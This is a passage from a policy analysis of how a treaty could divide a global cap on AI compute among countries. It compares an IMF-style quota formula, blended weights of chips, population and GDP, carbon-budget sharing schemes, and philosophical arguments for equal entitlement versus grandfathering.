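Three years later the increase had still not taken effect. It requires consent from members holding 85% of quotas. By 29 October 2025, 132 members holding 72.78% had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not, and without it the total could have reached at most 82.6%. The IMF's board extended the deadline to May 2026 and then to 15 November 2026.

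Lawder and Shalal of Reuters reported that Congress had not approved the American quota increase by April 2026, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his predecessor, Janet Yellen, both supported it. Bessent was still seeking approval in mid-October, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). In late November the IMF's page on members' quotas still mentioned only the increases from the Fourteenth Review, agreed in 2010. The American veto had also kept that reform from taking effect until Congress ratified it in December 2015 (Montanino, 2015, *Here’s Why Congress’ Decision to Ratify IMF Reform is Important*).

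It is striking that an increase which left American power untouched has taken so long. Congress was being asked for money, not for votes.

Changing the shares has been even slower. In 2023 the members set a deadline of June 2025 for possible approaches to realignment, including a new formula. The deadline slipped to spring 2026, and members replaced the promised approaches with a set of principles, as the Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group that monitors the IMF and World Bank, complained. These Diriyah principles call for shares that better reflect members' positions in the world economy, protection for the poorest members, and no "excessive change" for any member in a single review, but they contain no numbers. Members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets its own standards, but have agreed to work on a new one.

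In September 2026, finance ministers and central bank governors from the BRICS group, which includes China, India, Brazil and Russia, again called for the IMF's governance to reflect changes in the world economy. A report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *金磚國家呼籲改革國際貨幣基金組織和世界銀行* (2026), attributes the delay to American fear of losing the veto. In his October statement, Bessent accepted that any realignment should use a new formula and reflect members' relative positions in the world economy.

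IMF members now want a new quota formula but disagree on what it should be. A formula based only on blended GDP would give the United States a share of about 20% after compression, which would secure its veto, and China about 16%, just enough for a veto of its own. The Atlantic Council notes that developing countries want to count GDP only at PPP, which would reduce the American share. Changing the formula takes 85% of the votes, according to Boston University (2025), so the United States can block any version it dislikes, and so can the Europeans if they vote together.

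### The disputed variables

Few people object to including GDP, though there is disagreement over how to convert it to a common currency. Most of the criticism concerns openness and variability, which together make up 45% of the formula.

Openness includes the full value of whatever crosses a border in either direction. If a Chinese factory imports $400 of parts and exports a finished phone for $500, China's openness grows by $900, even though the factory added only $100 of value. Trade between euro countries also counts, even though Germany needs no foreign currency to buy from France. Both features favour small trading economies, and Europe most of all. Countries with big home markets, such as the United States, do worse. Critics add that openness partly duplicates GDP, because big economies trade the most.

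The IMF usually answers that openness reflects a member's stake in the world economy, and that promoting trade is one of the IMF's purposes. It can also cite Greece, Ireland and Portugal, which had to borrow from it while they used the euro. Figures for value added in trade would remove the double counting, but they do not exist for all members, and one of the formula's agreed principles requires timely and widely available data. This last argument is the most convincing, but it justifies the measure only until better data are available.

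Variability is harder to defend. It is meant to show which members are likely to need a loan, but the formula measures swings in absolute amounts, so a large, stable economy can score higher than a small, unstable one. For example, Canada's export earnings can swing by far more SDRs than Malawi's, even though Malawi is the one that borrows from the IMF.

IMF staff took this criticism seriously. Their *Quota Formula Review* checked how well both variables matched members' need for IMF money and compared countries that had recently borrowed with those that had not. It found little connection between variability and that need. When the IMF's directors finished the review in January 2013, they reported considerable support for dropping variability. All the alternative formulas that staff tested in 2015 left it out. The directors later asked for more technical work on it during the Fifteenth Review.

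Variability still has a 15% weight in the formula because dropping it would mean deciding where that weight should go. Moving it to GDP would favour the largest economies, while moving it to openness would favour Europe. A compute treaty could easily end up with a similar variable that no country believes in but that stays because countries can't agree on how to reassign its weight.

Reserves attract less criticism because they carry so little weight. The formula includes them to show a member's ability to contribute, but critics object that this rewards governments for accumulating foreign currency, sometimes by holding down their exchange rates.

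### A compute version

The IMF's formula would need new variables before it could divide a compute cap. The next table pairs each of the IMF's variables with a counterpart, matched by purpose rather than name, and lists the figures used in the worked example.

| IMF variable and weight | Purpose at the IMF | Compute counterpart | Figures used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 50% | Economic size | GDP | 2025 GDP, 60% market-rate and 40% PPP |
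| Openness, 30% | Stake in the world economy | Compute that a country sells to or buys from others | All trade and other current payments, as a stand-in |
| Variability, 15% | Likely need for a loan | Shortage of compute | Population share minus chip share, if above zero |
| Reserves, 5% | Ability to contribute | Existing chips | Holdings |

No public dataset records how much compute crosses borders, so ordinary trade is used as a proxy. The trade shares are approximate. A group's shortage is the amount by which its share of the world's people exceeds its share of the world's chips. China has 17.2% of the people and 10% of the chips, a gap of 7.2 points. The gaps of all the groups add up to 67.8 points, so China has 10.6% of the total shortage. The United States has no shortage. Treating the rest of the world as one block hides countries such as the United Arab Emirates, whose share of chips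 exceeds their share of people, but this changes the results only slightly.

| Group | Blended GDP (%) | Openness (%) | Shortage (%) | Chips (%) | Raw share (%) | Compressed share (%) | Quota (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.5 | 12 | 0 | 72 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 3.28 |
| China | 17.8 | 10 | 10.6 | 10 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 2.58 |
| European Union | 16.4 | 30 | 2.2 | 4 | 17.8 | 18.3 | 3.66 |
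| India | 5.5 | 2 | 24.8 | 1 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 1.36 |
| Rest of the world | 38.7 | 46 | 62.4 | 13 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 9.12 |

The United States' share is 0.50 × 21.5 + 0.30 × 12 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 72 = 18.0%. Compression applies to each country separately, so the last two columns are based on a rough division of the EU and the rest of the world into individual countries. If the EU joined as one member, its share would fall from 18.3% to 16.5%, a loss of about 350,000 H100e.

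The United States would have to give up 77% of its compute. China could increase its own by 29%, the EU would get more than four and a half times what it has, and India nearly seven times. The EU would have the largest quota of the four because of its openness, which is a strange result for a region with 4% of the chips. The United States and China would surely both ask for trade between EU members to be excluded. If it were, and the EU's share of openness fell to 15%, the EU's raw share would drop by 4.5 points, or 900,000 H100e.

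### Where the analogy fails

GDP carries over from the IMF without much trouble. The other three variables do not.

Openness has a clear meaning for an institution that deals with international payments, but it is less obvious why a country that rents out its data centres to foreigners should get a larger share of a compute cap than one whose companies use their own. A host such as Malaysia would receive quota for chips that serve Chinese or American customers, and the customers' countries might receive quota for the same chips.

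The shortage measure has a worse defect, because it reduces a country's quota when the country acquires more chips. Suppose China buys an extra million H100e before the base date. Its share of the world's chips rises from 10% to 14.3%, which adds 0.2 points to its raw share, but its measured shortage shrinks, which subtracts 0.9 points. China's quota would end up about 140,000 H100e smaller. This removes the incentive to buy early, but it gives governments a reason to hide the chips they have. Negotiators could avoid the problem by using population instead, but the measure would then have little to do with variability.

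Existing chips resemble reserves only superficially. A member with large reserves can lend them, which benefits everyone, whereas a country with many chips uses up the compute that the cap limits. Its chips are given weight to persuade it to sign, and a weight of 5% is hardly enough, since it adds only 3.6 points to the American raw share. If chips and openness swapped weights, the raw share of the United States would rise from 18% to 33%, while China's would stay at 14%. The choice of weights would therefore matter more to the United States than the list of variables, as it did to White in 1943.

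The larger difference is that an IMF quota obliges a country to pay, while a compute quota only gives it permission. A government that wants a bigger IMF quota has to find the money for it, which may restrain its demands a little, although China and others clearly think the votes are worth the price. Asking for more compute quota would cost nothing, so a country could claim a large one and decide later whether to buy any chips. The IMF can also lend out the contribution of a member that never borrows, but if a country never uses its compute quota, that part of the cap sits idle unless someone else is allowed to lease it.

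A treaty could create a similar duty by charging for quotas. At $1,000 per H100e a year, the American quota in the table would cost $3.3 billion. India's would cost $1.4 billion, which is more than the budget of its public AI programme, so India might decline the part it could not use or lease out. The fee would reduce exaggerated claims, but it would also let rich countries keep quotas that poor ones had to refuse.

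The IMF also divides a total that has grown over the decades, so it can change shares without reducing any country's quota. A compute cap set at the existing stock leaves no growth to divide, so the United States would face its 77% cut at once. The IMF's method could work only if the cap was rising. If countries started from their present shares, the cap grew by half and the compute formula divided the growth, the United States' share would fall from 72% to about 53% without it having to scrap any chips.

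Countries would have to decide voting rules separately. If a treaty tied votes to compute quotas and kept the IMF's 85% threshold, the United States could block changes with its 16.4% share, as could the EU's members if they voted together, but China could not with 12.9%. China already objects to this arrangement at the IMF and would be unlikely to accept it again for a technology it considers strategic. Giving China a veto as well would require a threshold above 87.1%, and the formula would then be as hard to change as the IMF's.

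## Blended formulas

A compute treaty could divide the cap using a weighted average of each country's shares of chips, population and GDP, which would be simpler than the IMF formula. The weights could stay fixed, change over time or apply only to growth in the cap. Any version could also guarantee small states a minimum share or limit large ones to a maximum.

### Fixed weights

With fixed weights, a country's share is

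sᵢ = a × hᵢ + b × pᵢ + c × yᵢ, where a + b + c = 1.

Here hᵢ, pᵢ and yᵢ are the country's shares of the world's chips, population and GDP, and a, b and c are the weights. The weights add up to one, so the national shares do too. The table shows two simple blends under the example cap of 20 million H100e, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Group | Half chips, half population (%) | Quota (million H100e) | One third each for chips, population and GDP (%) | Quota (million H100e) |
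|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38.1 | 7.62 | 34.1 | 6.82 |
| China | 13.6 | 2.72 | 14.6 | 2.92 |
| European Union | 4.8 | 0.95 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
| India | 9.4 | 1.88 | 7.4 | 1.49 |
| Rest of the world | 34.2 | 6.83 | 34.7 | 6.94 |

The United States would give up about half its compute under either mixture, compared with 94% under equal shares per person. The three-way blend gives the United States almost exactly the 35% share it gets in the Plan A scenario, but China gets 14.6% instead of 20%. Adding GDP affects the EU most, nearly doubling its quota, and cuts India's by about a fifth.

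### A carbon budget divided with one number

The best worked precedent comes from climate research. Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, asked how countries might divide the carbon dioxide that the world could still emit. They put this budget at 1,400 billion tonnes from 2013 onwards, for an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Their formula has a single adjustable number, w, which they call the sharing index:

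sᵢ = (1 − w) × (fᵢ ÷ F) + w × (pᵢ ÷ P),

where fᵢ is the country's emissions, F is the world's, and pᵢ and P are the two populations. At w = 0, every country keeps its present share of emissions. At w = 1, the budget follows population. To smooth out unusual years they averaged emissions over five years, and they used the population forecast for the time when the world reaches nine billion people.

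| Region | Emissions only, w = 0 (%) | Middle setting, w = 0.5 (%) | Population only, w = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and neighbours | 27 | 22 | 17 |
| North America | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| India and neighbours | 7 | 16 | 25 |

The middle setting gave the Chinese region about 310 billion tonnes, roughly a fifth less than it would have received by keeping its present share. North America received about 170 billion, a reduction of more than a third on the same basis.

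Raupach and colleagues then calculated how fast each region would have to cut its emissions to stay within its budget. With population alone, North America would have to cut more than 15% a year, compared with 1.4% for Africa. Moving from w = 0 to the middle of the scale raised North America's required rate by only about 30% and lowered Africa's by about 70%. They concluded that a blend was the most viable option, because the poorest countries could not accept w = 0 and the rich countries could not accept population alone.

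This supports blends in general more than it supports any particular weight for compute. A country can spread a carbon budget over decades, whereas a cap on the stock of chips applies as soon as it takes effect. In the carbon example, both large emitters lost from a shift towards population, but with compute the same shift takes chips from the United States and gives China more, so the two governments would disagree from the start.

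When Raupach and colleagues replaced emissions with GDP, the shares changed only moderately, because rich countries tend to have large shares of both. Countries' shares of chips and GDP differ much more. Replacing chips with GDP in the half-and-half blend would cut the American share from 38.1% to 15.2% and raise the EU's from 4.8% to 11.8%, so negotiators dividing compute could not use GDP as a stand-in for existing holdings.

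### Where the United States and China draw level

Under a blend of chips and population, there is one weight at which the two powers get equal quotas. If a is the weight on chips, they are equal when

72a + 4.2 × (1 − a) = 10a + 17.2 × (1 − a).

The United States' share of existing chips is 62 percentage points higher than China's, while China's share of world population is 13 points higher than the United States'. If chips have weight a and population has weight 1 − a, the two countries get equal shares of the cap when 62a = 13 × (1 − a), so a = 13 ÷ 75, or 17.3%. Each of the two would then get 16.0% of the cap, about 3.2 million H100e. India would get 3.0 million, the EU 1 million and all other countries 9.6 million. With any higher weight on chips, the United States would get more than China.

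A government that wanted parity would therefore have to weight population nearly five times as heavily as chips. Keeping the United States ahead by Plan A's ratio of 1.75 to one would require a weight of about 32% on chips, and the two-to-one ratio in the American H200 export rule would require about 37%.

Adding GDP changes the answer, and the direction of each government's interest depends on how the treaty measures it. At market exchange rates the United States leads China by 9.5 points, so GDP does part of the work that chips did. At purchasing power parity China leads by 5 points. If c is the weight on GDP, the weight on chips that produces equal quotas is

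a = 0.173 − 0.30c with market-rate GDP, or a = 0.173 − 0.107c with PPP GDP.

| Weight on GDP | Weight on chips (%) | Weight on population (%) | Share for each country (%) | Quota for each (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 82.7 | 16.0 | 3.19 |
| 25%, market-rate | 9.8 | 65.2 | 16.3 | 3.27 |
| 50%, market-rate | 2.3 | 47.7 | 16.7 | 3.35 |
| 25%, PPP | 14.7 | 60.3 | 16.8 | 3.35 |
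| 50%, PPP | 12.0 | 38.0 | 17.6 | 3.52 |

The weight on chips falls even when GDP is measured at PPP, which favors China, because GDP replaces population in the blend and China's lead in population is larger. Once market-rate GDP has a weight of more than about 58%, the United States gets the larger quota even if existing chips count for nothing. Market-rate GDP at that weight would be an attractive fallback for American negotiators, who could give up all credit for past investment in chips and still get a larger quota than China.

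The equal-share weight also depends on whose chip data the negotiators accept. In a blend of only chips and population, the weight equals 13 ÷ (13 + g), where g is the American lead in chips in percentage points. Epoch AI's older estimate, 75% for the United States and 15% for China in May 2025, gives a weight of 17.8%. Counting chips by owner, with the United States at 74% and China at 5%, gives 15.9%. Europe 2031 notes that the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, assumes 87% and 11% for 2026, which gives 14.6%.

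Chinese figures would move the equal-share weight much further, doubling it to 34%. Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in September 2026 that the United States had 46% of global computing capacity and China 21% (Li 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu's shares appear to cover computing of all kinds, so they don't contradict the estimates for AI chips. But a Chinese delegation would probably propose the broader measure, since it gives China more and the United States less at any given weight on holdings.

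### Weights that move over time

A treaty could start from existing holdings and shift towards population on a schedule. The climate version is called contraction and convergence, and Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London campaign group, promoted it from the 1990s. Contraction means that the world's total emissions shrink every year. Convergence means that national shares move from present emissions to equal amounts per person by an agreed date, with 2030, 2040 and 2050 among the dates suggested. In its simplest form, for a period of T years,

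sᵢ(t) = (1 − t ÷ T) × hᵢ + (t ÷ T) × pᵢ,

where t is the number of years since the start. *Convergence formula*, a guide to an interactive climate model, presents this kind of transition as a possible framework for allocating tradeable quotas, and lets users drag the convergence year to see the effect. Raupach and colleagues regard their own formula as a simplified form of the same idea, applied to the whole carbon budget at once instead of to each year's emissions.

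The next table uses a ten-year period and a constant cap of 20 million H100e. All quotas are in millions of H100e.

| Group | Start | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.40 | 11.69 | 7.62 | 3.55 | 0.84 |
| China | 2.00 | 2.29 | 2.72 | 3.15 | 3.44 |
| European Union | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| India | 0.20 | 0.87 | 1.88 | 2.89 | 3.56 |
| Rest of the world | 2.60 | 4.29 | 6.83 | 9.37 | 11.06 |

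China would overtake the United States after about eight years and three months, when the weight on chips falls to 17.3%. If a fifth of American chips failed or became obsolete each year, the United States could stay within its quota for about six years by replacing fewer of them. After that it would have to switch off working chips. The linear schedule removes the same 1.36 million H100e every year from a shrinking total, so the cut in the tenth year is 62% of what remains. A constant percentage cut, about 25% a year, would avoid such a large cut at the end but would remove more chips in the early years.

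A growing cap makes convergence much easier. If the cap doubled each year, the US quota would rise in every year except the last, even as the US share of the cap fell from 72% to 4.2%.

Contraction and convergence had respectable support in climate policy. *C&C in Garnaut Report*, an extract from Ross Garnaut's 2008 review for Australia's governments, notes that India had promoted it and that official advisers in Germany and Britain had discussed it favourably. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's climate advisory committee, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he could not imagine a fair and doable deal without roughly equal emission rights per person by mid-century.

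Garnaut thought the simple formula was too harsh on countries such as China, whose emissions per person were near the world average but still growing fast. According to the Climate Change Authority's *Targets and Progress Review Final Report*, he proposed letting developing countries' allocations grow at half the rate of their GDP for a transitional period, if that was faster than the simple formula allowed. Rich countries' allocations would shrink more quickly to offset this.

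Compute quotas would rarely need this adjustment. China has only about 58% of the world's average compute per person and India about 6%, so simple convergence already makes their quotas grow rapidly. On the ten-year schedule, China's quota grows by 7% in the first year and still by more than 4% in the last. The adjustment would begin to matter over a longer period. With 30 years to converge and China's economy growing at 4% a year, its quota growth under the simple formula would fall below half of GDP growth, or 2%, after about eight years.

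The weakness of any schedule is that its largest transfers come late. India would have to accept a small quota now in return for an American promise of deep cuts in year nine, and a later president could break that promise. If the schedule moved part of the quota at the start, the United States would give up more, but India would depend less on the promise.

### Sharing only the growth

Negotiators could also leave existing chips alone and divide only what the treaty adds. If C₀ is the world's stock when the treaty begins and C is the later cap, a country's quota is

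qᵢ = hᵢ × C₀ + xᵢ × (C − C₀),

where xᵢ is its share of population or GDP. The table shows each group's share after the cap has doubled from 20 million to 40 million H100e and after it has quadrupled to 80 million. The figures in brackets are quotas in millions of H100e.

| Group | Growth by population, cap doubled | Growth by population, cap quadrupled | Growth by market-rate GDP, cap doubled | Growth by market-rate GDP, cap quadrupled |
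|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38.1% (15.2) | 21.2% (16.9) | 49.1% (19.6) | 37.6% (30.1) |
| China | 13.6% (5.4) | 15.4% (12.3) | 13.3% (5.3) | 15.0% (12.0) |
| European Union | 4.8% (1.9) | 5.1% (4.1) | 11.0% (4.4) | 14.5% (11.6) |
| India | 9.4% (3.8) | 13.6% (10.9) | 2.3% (0.9) | 2.9% (2.3) |
| Rest of the world | 34.2% (13.7) | 44.7% (35.8) | 24.4% (9.8) | 30.1% (24.1) |

When only growth in the cap is allocated by population or GDP, the resulting shares match those of a blend that gives existing chips a weight of C₀ ÷ C, where C₀ is the starting cap and C is the new one. Doubling the cap gives chips half the weight, and quadrupling it gives them a quarter. The United States and China reach equal quotas when the cap is about 5.8 times its starting level if the growth is allocated by population, but never if it is allocated by market-rate GDP.

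The rule's great attraction is that nobody has to switch anything off, but it would be a severe change for American companies. The United States would be entitled to 4.2% of the additions under the population version or 26.1% under the GDP version, compared with the 78% that 何 reported for the first half of 2026. The GDP version is probably the most that Washington could be persuaded to accept, and India would gain very little from it.

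The speed of the change depends on how fast the cap rises. A cap that followed the market, which Emberson found to be doubling every seven months, would quadruple in 14 months but restrain nobody. A cap that grew 10% a year would take about seven years to double and 15 to quadruple.

The rule works only if the cap is above the existing stock, so a treaty signed in December 2026 would have to start with a cap of roughly 50 million H100e. The percentages in the table would stay the same after each doubling.

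The drafters would have to define "keeping" existing chips. If owners may replace a chip that fails, a country keeps its original allowance forever. If the allowance expires with the chip, the retired capacity goes back into the pool, and shares change even under a constant cap. If a fifth of chips retire each year, three years of retirements would change shares about as much as doubling the cap.

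The growth rule does little to discourage early buying. Suppose negotiators have already fixed the later cap at 40 million H100e, and China buys an extra million before the base date. China keeps those chips, but they leave one million less growth to divide, of which it would have received 17.2%. Its quota therefore rises by 828,000, almost as much as the 857,000 it would gain under pure grandfathering with a cap of 20 million. With the 20 million cap and one third of the weight on chips, the same purchase would raise its quota by only 286,000.

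### Floors and ceilings

Any of these formulas can have limits added. If rᵢ is the share that the basic formula gives a country, its final share is

sᵢ = the smaller of the ceiling and k × rᵢ, but never less than the floor,

where k is a number chosen so that all the shares still add up to one. The next table adds a 25% ceiling to the three-way blend. The United States is the only country above the ceiling, so everyone else's share rises by about 14%.

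| Group | Three-way blend (%) | With a 25% ceiling (%) | Quota with the ceiling (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.1 | 25.0 | 5.00 |
| China | 14.6 | 16.6 | 3.32 |
| European Union | 9.2 | 10.4 | 2.09 |
| India | 7.4 | 8.5 | 1.69 |
| Rest of the world | 34.7 | 39.5 | 7.90 |

The effect of a ceiling on each country's share depends on the formula it is applied to, so it is not a neutral protection against dominance. With equal shares per person, a 15% ceiling would take quota from China and India and give some of it to the United States.

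A floor for small states would take little compute from other countries. Tuvalu, which has no significant chip holdings, would get about a dozen H100e from the three-way blend. A floor of 0.01% of the cap would give it 2,000, enough to reach Miotti's proposed training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Even if 40 small states needed the floor and would otherwise get nothing, it would take only 0.4% of the cap, or 80,000 H100e, from the others. That would be worthwhile if it gave countries without data centres a reason to join the treaty instead of hosting chips outside it. A floor five times as high would help more countries but could easily take several percent of the cap.

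Governments may care more about limits on losses than about limits on shares. A treaty might guarantee that no country would have to give up more than half its chips at the start. Combined with equal shares per person, this would guarantee the United States 36% and leave 64% for everyone else to divide by population. Protecting the largest holder in this way can make smaller holders lose chips they would otherwise have kept. The EU, for example, would get about 735,000 H100e, slightly less than it has now, whereas a pure per-person rule would give it more than it has now.

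### Are the weights arbitrary?

One objection to blends is that nobody can derive the weights from a principle. Anyone can pick a target for the American share and work backwards to a formula that produces it. For example, a 35% share requires a weight of 45.4% on chips, with the rest on population. Harry Dexter White had the IMF's first formula built this way, and a compute formula would probably be built the same way.

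In a smaller example from climate policy, an opinion piece in Crikey, an Australian news site, accused Garnaut of manipulating contraction and convergence to plead Australia's special case, after he had warned that such pleading gets in the way of international agreement. The position of fast-growing countries provides a separate rationale for his modification. But when a formula has several adjustable parts, a government that likes the result will find it hard to prove that it didn't choose those parts to get that result.

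Equal weights don't solve the problem, because their effect depends on how negotiators list the measures. Suppose they count market-rate GDP and PPP GDP as separate measures and give each of the four measures a quarter of the weight. GDP then has half the total weight instead of a third. The American share falls from 34.1% to 29.3%, a loss of 970,000 H100e, and China gains about 255,000. Raupach and colleagues similarly argue that the balance between measures of development, such as emissions and GDP, and measures of population matters most in dividing carbon. Negotiators could make the list harder to manipulate by agreeing on the weight of each broad claim before choosing the statistics.

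People can disagree even about whether a measure should raise or lower a country's share. Raupach and colleagues' basic formula gives high emitters larger budgets. When they instead counted past emissions against a country's budget, the required cuts in developed regions became very large. Kulionis and colleagues call the division of global environmental limits among countries "highly normative". More data would not settle whether a country with a large stock of chips should get more of the cap or less.

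Each extra measure also gives governments something else to argue about and distort. The EU gains far more when GDP replaces chips than when population does, while India gains more from population. Adding GDP to a blend of chips and population therefore sets two potential allies against each other. A three-way blend also needs inspectors for chips, demographers for population and economists for GDP. Using three measures weakens the incentive to cheat on any one of them, but a government can still choose the one that is easiest to distort, probably GDP. The safest blends therefore have few measures and rely on figures that outsiders can check.

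Defenders of blends can reply that several claims are valid at once. Existing holders have built data centres that people use, every person has some claim to a scarce resource, and larger economies have more work for the chips to do. A formula with one measure also chooses weights, because it gives one claim 100% and the others zero, and this needs at least as much justification as giving each a third. This is a persuasive defence of blending, but it doesn't justify particular weights, such as a third rather than a quarter.

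A common formula also makes governments consider what would happen if everyone reasoned as they do. Because the same weight applies to every country, a government that asks for a larger share must also show what everyone else would get. If each of the five groups instead claimed the larger of its chip share and its population share, the claims would add up to 168% of the cap. Raupach and colleagues recommend a similar test for carbon, in which a country asks whether it would accept the worldwide result if others acted consistently with the share it proposes for itself.

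In a blend of chips and population, each extra percentage point of weight on chips gives the United States about 136,000 H100e. China gives up only 14,000 of that and the EU 3,000, while India gives up 34,000 and the rest of the world 85,000. China could therefore concede a good deal on the weight in exchange for something it wanted more, such as access to better chips, and most of the lost compute would come from other countries. India and the smaller states would have good reason to insist on taking part in any negotiation between the United States and China over the weight.

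## Is it fair: equal entitlement or returns to investment

How much weight a formula should give to existing chips depends partly on whether owning chips gives anyone a moral claim to keep running them after countries agree on a limit. Philosophers have debated a close parallel, the right to emit greenhouse gases, since the early 1990s. Most reject grandfathering, which bases shares on past emissions, though a few defend limited versions. Some of their arguments also apply to compute, but others depend on facts about the atmosphere.

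### Owning a chip and being allowed to run it

Today a company that buys a chip can generally run it without permission. A cap would separate owning a chip from having permission to run it, as catch quotas do for fishing boats. A skipper without a quota still owns the boat and can sell it.

A chip's value comes from the work and money that went into producing it, while a permission is worth something only because governments have limited the total. Suppose an H100 costs $25,000 and earns $30,000 over five years under the cap, after running costs. Without the cap, competitors would have bought more chips until the earnings fell towards the cost. The extra $5,000, or $1,000 a year, is therefore the value of the permission. If a treaty gave permissions free to existing owners, those with chips in the United States would receive about $72 billion under the example cap of 20 million H100e. Under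 a tighter cap that let each chip earn $100,000, they would receive about $1.1 trillion. These earnings are invented to illustrate how much money could depend on who gets the permissions.

A strong right to own chips therefore doesn't settle who may run them. With equal shares per person, American owners would still own all 14.4 million H100e but could run only 840,000. They could sell the rest to buyers in countries with room under their quotas. Owners can reply that property is worth little if nobody may use it. That is true of chips they can't sell, and it is a good reason to compensate them, but it isn't a reason to give the permission to the present owner instead of a buyer.

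### The case for equal entitlement

Supporters of equal shares can argue that nobody had earned a right to a fixed part of the world's compute before the cap, because no such right existed. The cap also protects people everywhere, including those in countries with no chips, who would suffer too if AI went badly wrong. And nobody chooses whether to be born in a country with 41,500 H100e per million people or one with 140. If none of this gives an American a better claim than an Indian, an equal share for each person looks like the natural starting point.

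Owners have some claim to go on using the chips they have, because they were already running them lawfully and the treaty restricts that freedom rather than handing out a new benefit. This doesn't give them a claim to a fixed percentage of the world's compute, because anyone who could buy a chip was equally free to run it. A company that planned to buy its first chip next year loses the same freedom.

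The shared danger is a strong reason to set the cap low enough and to give every country a voice in setting it, but it has little bearing on how to divide the chips. Similarly, people who live near a chemical plant have a claim to safety, to a say in how the plant operates and to compensation if it leaks, but not to an equal share of what it produces.

The argument from the accident of birth is harder to dismiss, but it leads to a broader conclusion than equal compute. The philosopher Simon Caney favours global equality but rejects equal emission rights. His *Just Emissions* (2012) argues that egalitarians care about a person's whole bundle of goods, so someone with fewer emission permits can have more of something else. Caney thinks a single good needs its own principle of fairness only if there is a special reason to treat it separately, and he finds none for emissions.

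The usual reason for giving each person an equal share of the atmosphere is that it belongs to everyone. Caney answers that the same is true of minerals under the deep sea, fish in the open ocean, satellite orbits and the radio spectrum. Common ownership would then give each person an equal share of the total value of all these things, which doesn't require an equal share of each. University of Bristol's *Sharing the world's natural resources* makes the related objection that forests and soils also absorb emissions, and many of them lie within national borders.

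This argument from common ownership applies poorly to compute because people make chips. The nearest thing to a commons is the amount of AI computing the world can tolerate without unacceptable danger. It resembles a commons in that nobody created it outright and one country's use leaves less for the rest. But it grows when companies and governments guard and supervise their chips well, so they deserve part of the credit for its size. Even if it is a commons, it is one among many, and Caney's objection still applies.

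Some goods do seem to call for equal shares regardless of what else people have. Caney takes the example of votes from the economist James Tobin. A rich citizen should not have fewer votes to make up for having more money. But Caney compares the ability to emit greenhouse gases to holidays and larger houses, which people may have in unequal amounts. Compute might belong with votes if control of AI came to decide wars or elections, because extra income would do little to make up for living under another country's power. This is probably the best reason to treat compute separately, but it supports a ceiling on any one country's share more than equal shares per person, which would give India and China each over four times the American quota.

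Caney also points out that other things can substitute for an emission permit. A person who may emit only three-quarters of a tonne loses nothing that matters if efficient equipment gives them as much energy as someone who may emit a full tonne. Likewise, a country with better software can do the same work with fewer chips. A hospital that needs its scans read has little reason to care where the chips are, as long as no foreign government can cut off the service.

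If countries can lease their quotas, the quotas are in effect money. Caney credits this point to the philosophers John Broome and Andrew Williams, who made it about tradeable emission permits. At $1,000 per H100e a year, all the quotas under the example cap would be worth $20 billion a year, or about $2.40 per person worldwide. In the tighter case, at $15,000, they would be worth about $36 per person. Equal compute quotas would therefore do very little to reduce inequality between countries unless AI became far more valuable than in either example.

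Negotiators might still prefer to deal with compute alone, because they would never finish if they had to agree on global justice first. Caney thinks they could use a minimal standard, such as meeting everyone's basic needs, and leave the larger disagreements open. He adds that bringing in other issues can make a deal easier. According to the American diplomat Richard Benedick, countries agreed to protect the ozone layer only because they linked limits on the harmful gases to new technology, aid for poorer countries and the threat of trade restrictions. Under a compute treaty, some governments could similarly accept fewer chips in return for things they needed more.

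### Basic needs and the worst off

Caney would work backwards from what people are entitled to. Someone applying his method to compute would ask what AI services clinics, schools and farms need, how many chips those services require, and whether something else would work as well. People's needs differ, so they would not all get an equal amount. A country with few doctors may need more AI help per person than one with many.

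A treaty could approximate this by guaranteeing each country a minimum and dividing the rest in proportion to existing holdings. The table shows the results for two minimums under the example cap.

| Guaranteed minimum (H100e per million people) | Part of the cap it uses (%) | US quota (million H100e) | India's quota (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 13.8 | 0.34 |
| 500 | 21 | 11.6 | 0.89 |

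Even the smaller minimum would raise India's quota by about 70% while reducing the United States' compute by only 4%, so an argument from basic needs is hard for rich countries to refuse. The argument also leaves most of the cap undivided, because it applies only until everyone has enough.

A stricter view gives priority to whoever is worst off, even above the minimum. That counts against equal shares per person, which don't distinguish between rich and poor countries. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, cite an estimate that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. If only those people received the $20 billion a year, each would get about $29 instead of $2.40. Negotiators could also build this priority into the quotas by reversing the sign of the UN's income adjustment, so that poorer countries got more compute.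 But if the aim is to help the poorest people, cash or electricity may do more for them than either approach.

### The case for returns to investment

In *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011), the philosopher Luc Bovens quotes an earlier paper in which Caney wrote that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended grandfathering. Bovens then defends a limited form of it, starting from John Locke's theory of how people come to own land. People may fence off and work part of a common if they leave enough equally good land for others and take no more than they can use. When no more land is available on those terms, the fencing stops, and people keep the unequal farms they have. Bovens argues that early industry used the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions in the same way, which gives industrial countries some claim to go on using it.

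Chips fit Locke's theory of property better than emissions do. In an explanation Bovens discusses, Leigh Raymond says the theory has had little influence on climate policy because nobody works a particular piece of the air and emissions are only a by-product of useful activity. A data centre, by contrast, is a particular thing that somebody built, and computing is its purpose. But this mainly supports the owners' claim to the chips themselves. Justifying quotas also requires showing that running chips while there was no limit creates a claim to run them once there is one.

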